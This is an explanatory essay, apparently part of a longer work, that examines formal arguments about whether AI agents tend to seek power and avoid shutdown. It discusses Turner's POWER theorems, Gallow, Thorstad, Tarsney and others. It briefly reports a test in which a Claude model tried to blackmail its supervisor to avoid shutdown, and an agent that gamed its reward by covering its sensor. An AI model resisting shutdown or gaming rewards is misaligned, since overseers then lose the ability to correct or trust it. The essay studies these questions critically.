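where M is the highest of the three room rewards. R(hallway) averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, and with uniform rewards the probability that Off wins works out at 1/2 − γ/4. At γ = 0.9 this is 27.5%. At γ = 0 it is 50%, because a robot that cares only about the next step compares one random number with another and gains nothing from the rooms beyond the hallway.

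### Power as average achievable value

To measure how much power an agent has in a given state, Turner and colleagues work out how well an optimal agent could do from there under each reward function, and take the average:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent can collect starting from s when the reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

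In the robot's world, the power of Off is 1/2, the average value of one random reward, since a robot that is off can't go anywhere else. The power of the hallway is 3/4, the average value of the highest of three random rewards. With 100 rooms, the hallway's power would be about 0.99. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

An agent can seek power under this definition without wanting the extra options. A robot that presses the second button only because it likes the garden counts as seeking power, even if it has no use for the kitchen or the garage. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

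More power is also not always useful. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going to a more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so large gains for a few can outweigh small losses for many. The ranking of states by power can also change if we average over a different set. If every reward function in the set rewards being off, then Off is the most powerful state.

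### Rearranging the rewards

The result would matter little if it held only for uniform random rewards. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by starting from any reward function and rearranging which states get which rewards. Suppose the robot's four final states have rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 0. These can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Off gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. They call the full set of rearrangements an *orbit*, and say a choice is optimal for "most" reward functions if at least as many members of every orbit favour it as favour the alternative.

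The proof starts with any reward function that makes Off the only best final state and exchanges the rewards of Off and the garden, so that the garden becomes the only best final state. Different functions remain different after the exchange, so at least as many functions favour the second button as favour the first. The exchange works because the second branch contains a copy of everything in the first, namely a state where the robot can stay forever. Chance can break this symmetry if it affects the two branches differently, and Turner and colleagues say that such irregularities can make their conditions hard to satisfy.

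"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless run, most reward functions make it optimal not to settle permanently in any given state. This includes harmless states. A cleaning robot could idle forever in the exact centre of a room, but for most reward functions it would do better somewhere else. The robot can still pass through the centre, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it can only avoid settling there by never shutting down. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible final states. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

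The same counting seems to occur in chess programs. A commenter on Turner's work described an experiment in which a chess engine scored positions with random numbers but still searched ahead for the best-scoring line. Deeper searches consistently beat shallower ones, even though play should have been equally bad at any depth. A branch with more positions in it is more likely to contain an extreme score, so the deeper engine favoured positions where it had more legal moves, which are good to have in real chess.

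However, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Simple reward functions may well be more likely than complicated ones, and it isn't clear that the counting argument still holds if they are. Shah at first argued that it would, because a rearranged function takes only slightly longer to describe than the original. But specifying one of N rearrangements takes about log₂ N extra bits. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, all N together are only about as probable as the single function they came from. A critic added that the description would also have to include enough of the environment to find suitable swaps, which could take far more bits. Shah withdrew the argument, though he still expected something similar to hold in practice.

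### When utility ranges over histories

So far, the robot's utility could depend only on states. Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, later worked out what happens when utility can depend on other things. In his example, an agent watches a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning that it can still choose pixels but its choices no longer affect what it sees.

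A smaller machine shows the same effects. It first either shuts down or stays on, then outputs a 0 or a 1 at each of three steps. If it stays on, it sees a lamp that is lit when it outputs a 1 and dark when it outputs a 0. If it shuts down, it sees a blank screen whatever it outputs. We draw a utility for each distinguishable outcome independently from the same distribution and ask how often shutting down is best.

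| What utility can depend on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes if it stays on | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last thing it sees | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Everything it sees | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| Everything it sees and does, with outputs after shutdown counting as actions | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |
| Everything it sees and does, with shutdown ending the history | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |

In the first two rows, staying on gives the machine more outcomes to choose from. If utility depends on everything the machine sees, this advantage grows very quickly with the number of later steps. With 50 later steps instead of three, shutdown is best in about one in 10¹⁵ draws. If utility depends only on the final state, staying on still has an advantage, but a much smaller one.

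The advantage disappears in the third row, because the machine can produce any of the eight outputs from 000 to 111 whether it is on or off. If utility can depend on those outputs, the eight histories after shutdown are as distinct as the eight in which the lamp responds, so a random utility function has no tendency to favour either branch. Turner proved that, for every utility function over actions and observations, exactly as many of its rearrangements favour the first move that kills the agent as favour any other first move. He assumes a deterministic environment, a fixed number of steps, an agent that picks the best option available, and the same finite set of actions at each step, including after death. He concluded that optimal behaviour for utility functions over actions and observations will tend to look like random twitching.

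Turner expected a similar result in environments that involve chance, but did not prove it. Chance can make shutdown more likely to be the best choice. Suppose the machine outputs only one digit after its first action, and while it is on, the lamp lights or stays dark at random. After shutdown, the machine can choose the better of two histories. If it stays on, each output leads to one of two histories with equal probability, so the output's expected utility is the average of two random numbers, which is rarely very high. With utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best about 59% of the time.

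The fourth row shows how much the result depends on the convention used to describe the same machine and program. A computer without power doesn't output anything, so it seems natural to say that its history ends when it shuts down. That leaves one history after shutdown and eight otherwise, and a random utility function favours staying on as strongly as in the second row. But Turner's convention also has a good basis, since an agent function gives an action for every percept sequence, including a sequence of blank screens.

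The fourth row also wouldn't justify predicting that an arbitrary program will probably try to stay on. It gives the chance that staying on is best if someone draws a utility function at random and the machine then optimizes it. The proof that every program maximizes some utility function fits the function to the program instead of drawing it at random. For example, a machine that decides by tossing a coin shuts down half the time under either convention, yet a utility function over histories fits it too. So the fact that some utility function fits every program doesn't imply a general drive towards power. To predict such a drive, we need to know something about where the utility function came from and what it leaves out.

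Turner drew a similar conclusion about coherence. Preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms correspond to utility functions, so his counts also apply to them. Coherence about coarse outcomes is some evidence that an agent would rather stay on, but coherence only about histories of actions and observations is not.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* approaches the same issue from decision theory. Gallow calls a decision "small world" if two different acts could lead to the same outcome, and "grand world" if each outcome includes enough detail to show which act the agent chose. He classes the model of Turner and colleagues as small-world. He thinks the risk argument needs grand-world decisions, because a real AI system might care about how it gets a result. For example, a system that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to stop calculating to take control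 of anything.

Gallow assigns random desires to an agent and finds that in any single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. This is compatible with the robot's 3/4. "Switch off" and "go to the garden" are equally likely to be better, and the second button is better more often only because the robot gets to choose again in the hallway. Gallow also finds this bias towards acts that allow more choices later, along with a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The latter bias favoured shutdown when the lamp was random. He warns that having more choices later is not the same as surviving or gaining resources, although the two may coincide in a particular decision.

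### Why extra resources need not help

An earlier proof, about resources, appears in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to formalize Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any capable AI system would have "basic drives" such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent has a pool of resources, and the resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region.

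Suppose the agent doesn't care about the state of one particular region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from that region if three conditions hold:

- The agent can extract the resources without permanently using up others, and without needing anything that its plans elsewhere require.
- The extracted resources are enough to carry out some plan in the other regions.
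- That plan gives a higher utility than anything the agent could achieve in the other regions without them.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a universe made of bits. An agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose the agent's home region contains four 0s, a neighbouring region contains four 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s at home as possible. If it uses only its own region, the most it can score is 2, by burning two bits and flipping the other two. If it burns all four of the neighbour's bits instead, it can flip all of its own and score 4, so every optimal strategy takes something from the neighbour.

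An agent that cares a little about the neighbouring region may still burn its bits. If each 1 there is worth 0.4, leaving the neighbour alone scores 2 + 1.6 = 3.6, which is still less than 4. If each is worth 0.6, leaving it alone scores 4.4, and the agent burns none of the neighbour's bits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version, in which the agent still takes a region's resources whenever it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region. They conclude that a powerful maximizer would leave people's surroundings alone only if its utility function gave it a strong enough reason to, or if taking the resources would lose it more than it gained.

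The result depends mostly on the third condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. That makes sense, because an agent that can do better with more resources will take them if nothing stands in the way. The twitching robot doesn't meet the condition. It already gets the highest possible score on the utility function that fits it, so more energy can't raise its score. That function falls outside the model, in which utility depends only on final states. Even if we describe the robot within the model, as indifferent to every final state, extra resources still can't improve its score.

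More ordinary goals can fail the condition too. An agent that wants one particular bit to be a 1, and finds that it already is, gains nothing by consuming the rest of the universe. In an uncertain world, the agent might still use more resources to make sure, for instance by guarding the bit. The argument then depends on how uncertain the agent is and how much it values a small increase in certainty, and the theorem doesn't determine either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the general point that a result with substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or environment gives only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals and situations.

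### Agents that don't optimize

Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues, and objects that their original result doesn't show that AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Two of the later theorems drop the assumption that the agent follows an optimal policy, which hardly any real system does.

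Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a property they call *retargetability*. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, which could be a utility function or an arbitrary number. A procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever a setting leads it to choose death, some rearrangement of that setting leads it to choose survival. If there are n such rearrangements and they never overlap, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that at least as many lead to survival as to death.

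Turner and Tadepalli use the example of a Pac-Man who can die to the ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six settings, one for each way of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a Pac-Man who maximizes utility survives in the other four. A Pac-Man who always picks the *worst* outcome also survives in four. One who ignores the setting and chooses at random survives two times in three. Another procedure has a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. All of these procedures satisfy Turner and Tadepalli's definition. A procedure that always chooses death does not, because no change to its setting makes it choose anything else.

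This makes the theorem very general, but it also changes what "tend to seek power" means. The random Pac-Man tends to seek power in this sense even though he pursues nothing. He survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. The tendency belongs to a collection of settings and outcomes, and a particular system may not share it. Turner and Tadepalli also apply their reasoning to the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, where a player has five actions. A procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward chooses something other than "down" under at least four times as many settings as it chooses "down", because there are four other actions, whether or not they lead to more power. The theorem is about larger sets of outcomes in general, and it applies to power when the agent has to keep its options open to reach the larger set.

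The relevant procedure for AI safety is training, which takes a reward function supplied by developers and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful general system is one that developers can direct towards many different tasks. The theorem also requires the rearranged settings to belong to the set of settings under consideration. If that set contains only reward functions that developers would actually use, applying the theorem requires checking that the swaps don't produce reward functions outside it.

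### Agents that have learned a goal

Another problem is that the reward function developers use in training doesn't necessarily become the system's goal. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli say that reward changes the network during training but doesn't ensure that the finished system will try to get reward in new situations. In 2023, Turner added a warning to one of his own posts about power-seeking. He wrote that its narrow technical claims were correct but that the post was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it treated reward functions as goals and assumed optimal policies.

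In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) try to extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, which they represent as a reward function. This doesn't have to be the function the developers used. It only has to be consistent with the rewards the agent received during training. Many reward functions usually meet this condition, because training never reaches every state. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutdown.

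Krakovna and Kramár use another swap, starting with a goal that is consistent with training and favours shutdown. They exchange the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. If neither state's reward affected the training data, the new goal is equally consistent with training. In this model the agent visits the shutdown state only once but can collect the swapped reward repeatedly in the other state, so if it is patient enough, the new goal favours staying on. They conclude that the power-seeking results apply to trained agents under these conditions and can help predict undesirable behaviour in new situations.

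In the robot's world, where Off keeps giving its reward, the probability that switching off is best depends on the details of training. Suppose the robot has learned that the kitchen is worth 0.6 and the garage 0.3, but training did not determine the values of Off and the garden. If we draw those two values uniformly between 0 and 1, switching off is best with probability 0.32. If the kitchen is worth 0.95 instead, the probability falls to about 0.05, because a robot that already knows of a very good option has little reason to switch off.

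The swap can fail in at least two ways. If the developers rewarded the agent for accepting shutdown during training, swapping the rewards would change the training data, so the goals that favour shutdown would have no counterparts. The developers would still have to worry about new situations that the agent doesn't treat as the same kind of shutdown. The swap can also fail if every state gives the agent a negative reward. Repeated visits then lower its total reward, so a patient agent does best by ending the run as soon as possible.

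Krakovna and Kramár assume an agent that competently pursues some goal, not necessarily the developers', in a situation it has never met. Suppose training instead produces a set of habits, like the dung beetle's. The finished system may press the second button because it always did so in training, or switch off because the new button looks like an old one. It has no reward for being off that could be swapped with another reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

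## From "power would help" to "the system will seek power"

Suppose that an advanced system has goals, and that power would help with most of the goals it might have. All three premises of the risk argument are then true on the goal-pursuit reading, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. People don't pursue everything that would help them. For a system, the drawbacks of seeking power may outweigh the benefits, or getting power may conflict with its other goals.

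### Being useful and being pursued

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the *instrumental convergence thesis* its standard form. He wrote that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers treat most of these as forms of power.

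Bostrom qualifies nearly every item. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and an agent may change its final goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. If equally capable rivals have already taken the available resources, a latecomer may have nothing to gain by expanding. The thesis applies most strongly to an agent that has no serious rivals and pursues a goal with no natural end, such as calculating digits of π.

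Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's statement and adds a third, which he thinks the risk argument needs:

- *Goal realization*: some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

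Even the claim that power would help depends on what it means for something to help with a goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two leading philosophical accounts of this and argues that neither supports the worrying conclusion.

It is harder to show that a system will seek power than that power would help it, because an agent usually has several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow gives a similar example. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. So the argument needs to establish what else the agent wants and what it would have to give up, as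 well as that power would be useful.

The third claim also concerns how far an agent would go to gain power. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues money. Far fewer people pursue it at great expense to others, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Most people wouldn't expect to succeed, but most also find the idea of having such control unappealing.

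Some people have suggested to Gallow that the costs of gaining power would be much lower for a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human. Bostrom's paper offers some support for this, since he expects that mature technology would make it possible to colonize much of the universe by building one self-copying space probe. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might use the extra resources to recount the paperclips indefinitely, if it had no better use for those resources. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that the costs are low without assuming something about the agent's desires.

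Gallow is right that costs depend on desires, but the suggestion still holds for an agent that cares only about some result in the world and not about how it gets there. Such an agent's costs are mainly time, materials and the risk of failure, and greater ability reduces those.

### How far wrong the goals would have to be

One informal argument for catastrophic goal pursuit is that developers will deploy *misaligned* systems, or ones with goals that people don't want them to have. Thorstad thinks this definition is too broad. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss.

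He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he argues that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality much better. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons.

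That answer is weak evidence, because a model that can describe the right action may not take it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point to tests in which models behaved badly. In one, a version of Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid a shutdown. The test shows that a sophisticated model can act against people to keep itself running, though it doesn't show how far such a model would go.

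Another critic made much the same point about degree as Thorstad, saying that states seek power but don't usually exterminate their rivals. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that states deter one another because each can do the others serious damage, and people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful system. They also suggest adding a premise about how people treat AI systems. If people constantly destroy and replace these systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals, their desire for survival or power is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

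This argument requires estimates of three probabilities: that a system seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both are true. If each were one half, purely for illustration, the product would be one in eight. Cappelen and colleagues say they need only a few percentage points, because instrumental convergence is just one of their reasons for doubting that alignment will succeed. Their reply therefore shows that someone can worry about catastrophe without accepting Thorstad's third claim, which is about a wide range of agents, but it doesn't establish that claim.

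### What the shutdown theorem leaves open

Thorstad objects that the theorem Turner and colleagues proved about rearranged rewards supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, which belongs later in the risk argument than the missing premise. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the system would try to disempower anyone in the first place. Thorstad also finds little argument for Turner and colleagues' conjecture about gathering resources at the expense of others. Power in their sense is useful even to an agent that wants to save the whales.

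Whether one agent's power reduces another's depends on the situation. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. For example, a system that makes sure nobody can use its off switch clearly takes that ability away from people. They lose real control, but far from all of it.

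Thorstad next objects that developers could easily fix the problem if the theorem were a good guide to it. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between states but can never leave, and every state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it at least as much as entering any of the rooms outside.

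When the patient robot could end in one off state or any of three rooms, it switched itself off with probability 1/4. If nine dream states replace the off state, there are twelve final states, each equally likely to be the best. Nine of them are in Dreamland, so the robot enters Dreamland with probability 3/4.

Anyone who trusts the counting has to accept this result, which would mean developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. The alternative is to say a sophisticated agent would realize that the dream states are all much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but points out that it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

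The alternative is more plausible, and the conclusion may still hold under it. A goal about the outside world, such as producing steel, gives every dream state the same value. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, and the robot goes there a quarter of the time, as before. The rooms can stand for outcomes that differ in how much steel they contain. But this defence relies on a claim about which differences AI systems will care about, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

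Thorstad also objects that what most rearranged goals favour says little about what a particular system will do. He uses an example with eight states, whose rewards are

(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

The first number is for shutdown and the second for the starting point. The next three are for a room on the left and the last three for a room on the right. The first state in each room is an entrance that the agent passes through once, after which it can go back and forth between the other two states. It can also stay in either of those two states in the right-hand room, but in only one of them in the left-hand room.

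An agent that wants the highest average reward gets 3 from shutting down, 2 from the left-hand room and 1 from the right-hand room, so it shuts down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the rewards become (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3) and the agent goes right. If we swap it with the first 2, they become (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1) and the agent goes left. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight numbers. Shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, a room is better in 1,210, and shutdown ties with a room in the other 149.

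Shutdown is therefore not the best choice under most arrangements of the rewards, but this agent still shuts down because it acts on the rewards it has. The other arrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't plausible that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped these values, even though they can be swapped on paper. Adding blackmail and murder as options makes a crime the best choice in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, but he is no more likely to commit one. He argues that a superintelligence with reasonably good training could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

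Krakovna and Kramár's version of the theorem partly answers this objection, because it considers only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Those are better candidates for the goals the agent could have learned. But training can be more likely to produce one goal than another even when both fit the training data equally well, so the objection still partly applies.

Turner himself reaches a conclusion close to Thorstad's in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He argues that the world determines which plans are possible and how likely each is to work, while the choice among them depends on how the system makes decisions. Suppose a dangerous plan has a 95% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 90% chance. A system that considers only the chance of success picks the dangerous plan. A system that rejects dangerous plans picks the safe one and gives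 up five percentage points in its chance of success, a loss that Turner calls the alignment tax. The plans and their chances of success don't determine which kind of system people will build.

A reader of Turner's essay defended counting with an example from physics. Someone who closes a sliding door between two containers of gas will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that opened and closed the door at the right moments could do it, but the count is still a good explanation of why an ordinary person fails. The reader thought AI might or might not be like this. Turner answered that one still can't appeal to the set of possible programs while ignoring how people select from it.

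Counting works for the gas because collisions keep mixing the particles, which makes the possible arrangements about equally likely. Training doesn't mix goals like this, since developers reward some behaviour and penalize other behaviour. It might mix the parts of a goal that never affect the reward, and the counting argument would be most useful for those parts.

### What random desires favour

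Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" examines what would follow if an agent's desires were random. He has doubts about this assumption and about whether an intelligent machine needs desires. Much technology works without desires, and a system trained for some task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. He nonetheless assumes that the machine has desires and that they are random, to see whether Bostrom's conclusion follows.

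In Gallow's model, the agent's desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers all have the same average, each is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it, and each is independent of the others. Given any two acts, each is then equally likely to be the better one. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best, and Gallow finds three such biases.

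The agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers also follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that act A leads to outcome W. An act with a certain outcome scores 1. An act that could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability scores √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2, because an average of four random numbers is rarely very high or very low. If the agent has one act of the first kind and two of the second, and no outcome can result from more than one of them, the certain act is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. In Gallow's own illustration, the three probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.

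He also proves that, when each outcome records which act the agent chose, each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three acts, that is at least 25% each, so no act can have more than a 50% chance. It is also unclear whether this bias makes AI more dangerous. The future might be more predictable without people, but a plan to get rid of them could depend heavily on how they responded. An agent that made itself more intelligent would also leave a lot to chance, since it can't know what it would choose afterwards.

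The bias towards keeping present desires supports one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. It may also care about the change itself, so it has three results to compare: keep and get *a*, keep and get *b*, or change and get *a*. If the values of these results are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be best, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow's calculation assumes that the agent judges the change by its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

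The bias towards having more choices later, which favoured the robot's second button, can be much stronger. If an agent is offered ten prizes with independent random values, one a day, and taking one ends the game, it passes up the first with probability 9/10. This bias can even work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and faces the same choice each time it survives. Every plan except stopping immediately begins with pulling the trigger, so an agent that settles on a complete plan at the start will probably play.

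It is also unclear whether this bias would turn an agent against people. People could threaten its existence, and so its future choices, but dealing with them also gives it more decisions to make. Gallow concludes that we should not think an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival, intelligence, technology or resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on instrumental convergence as supporting evidence, concedes that his analysis finds no bias towards self-preservation.

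In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that none of Gallow's models includes actions like the ones on Bostrom's list, and that one-off choices are irrelevant because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Gallow replied that he aimed to prove things about every possible decision, and that he extends the results to sequences of choices. He also asked critics to propose a better way to assign probabilities to desires. Because his results are so general, they can't show how strong any bias would be in the decisions that a real AI system would face, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

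Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". If someone asks him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either. So an agent could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do it. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about, and that the more useful question is how often an agent would seek power when success is unlikely and failure would have serious consequences.

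### When power can be ranked

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that agents tend to pursue power, and he tries to prove the part of that claim he thinks is true.

He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about from its present position. His "random agent" maximizes expected utility, breaks ties at random, and has utilities drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is, no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. A ranking of positions can be a convergent goal in three senses. Convergence is *weak* if the random agent, choosing between two positions, is at least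 as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, *strict* if it is more likely to choose it, and *absolute* if it is certain to choose it. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

| Position A gives more power than position B if | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others too | Strict |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and all small variations on them | Absolute |
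| The first condition holds after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| The second condition holds after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

The third kind of power guarantees only weak convergence because an extra lottery may be useful only to agents who would have chosen A anyway.

Gallow had complained that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful in the same way as free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results have consequences for behaviour, because an agent that is certain to prefer a more powerful position will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. He adds that the results cover survival, because a dead agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, which a living agent can usually get too.

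The argument about survival works only if "alive and doing nothing" and "dead" lead to the same outcomes. If outcomes include whether the agent is alive, as they do in the detailed decisions that Gallow considers, the dead agent's lottery isn't among the living agent's options. An agent might then prefer death for its own sake. Tarsney acknowledges that his argument is somewhat idealized and that real choices rarely satisfy the first two conditions in the table, since most actions close off some possibilities.

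He then proves that any definition of power will either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict what a random agent will do. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each position for an agent that gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0, and for one that gives a single outcome 1 and the others 0. The last column is for nearly absolute power, where the agent gets whichever outcome it picks 99% of the time and something worthless otherwise.

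| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome | Nearly absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three good outcomes) | 1 | 5/6 | 0.99 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.99 |

The easy-to-please agent would prefer the veto, and the hard-to-please agent would prefer the ability to favour an outcome. We can't say which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts the agent's choice, without knowing something about its goals.

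Nearly absolute power makes prediction easier, because it is worth 0.99 to both agents. Suppose each agent can favour one outcome and can gamble that position for nearly absolute power, getting 0 if the gamble fails. The hard-to-please agent will gamble if the chance of failure is below about 49%, and the easy-to-please agent will if it is below about 16%. But if the easy-to-please agent already has the veto, it won't gamble at all, because it is sure of a good outcome. Tarsney likewise makes exceptions for agents that expect to do very well without seeking power and for cases where seeking it has serious downsides.

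These calculations leave out agents that object to power-seeking itself, as Thorstad objects to robbing banks. Tarsney says that such objections would prevent us from being certain of any agent's choice. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is natural to suppose that it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. Thorstad would answer that we do know something, because developers train AI systems on human writing and select them for how they behave. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random.

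He expects convergence to be most informative if some future systems have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It would be much less informative about a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for that much control. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky, and it can rule out other things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life.

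## Reasons to expect goal-directed AI that do not rest on the definition

The goals of real AI systems will depend on what people want the systems to do and on how developers train them, rather than being random. Neither consideration relies on the textbook's definition of an agent, so each could support the risk argument's first premise, that advanced AI systems are agents, if "agent" means something that pursues goals. One further argument starts from what capable systems can do, and another from how compact their programs are.

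These arguments support different kinds of goal. Consider a system that writes software for a company:

- With a *goal within a task*, it steers towards a working program and finds ways round obstacles, but the goal ends with the task.
- With a *goal across tasks*, it brings the same aim to every job, such as a high score from whoever grades the work. It need not care about anything that happens after the grade.
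- With a *lasting goal about the world*, it wants some state of affairs, such as a larger market share for the company in twenty years, and treats each job as a means to that.

Any of these could give the system a reason to stop people from switching it off. A goal within a task provides that reason only until the program works, but a lasting goal provides it indefinitely and may also give the system a reason to behave well until it is in a stronger position. Fears that AI will take permanent control are mostly about lasting goals, although Shah warns that very powerful planning over a single day is probably unsafe too.

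### Demand

Shah expects developers to build goal-directed systems partly because people can easily phrase what they want from AI as a goal.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that AI could remain a *tool*. A tool, such as a route finder, calculates which action would score best and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will favor agents, because people who check and carry out a machine's suggestions slow it down.

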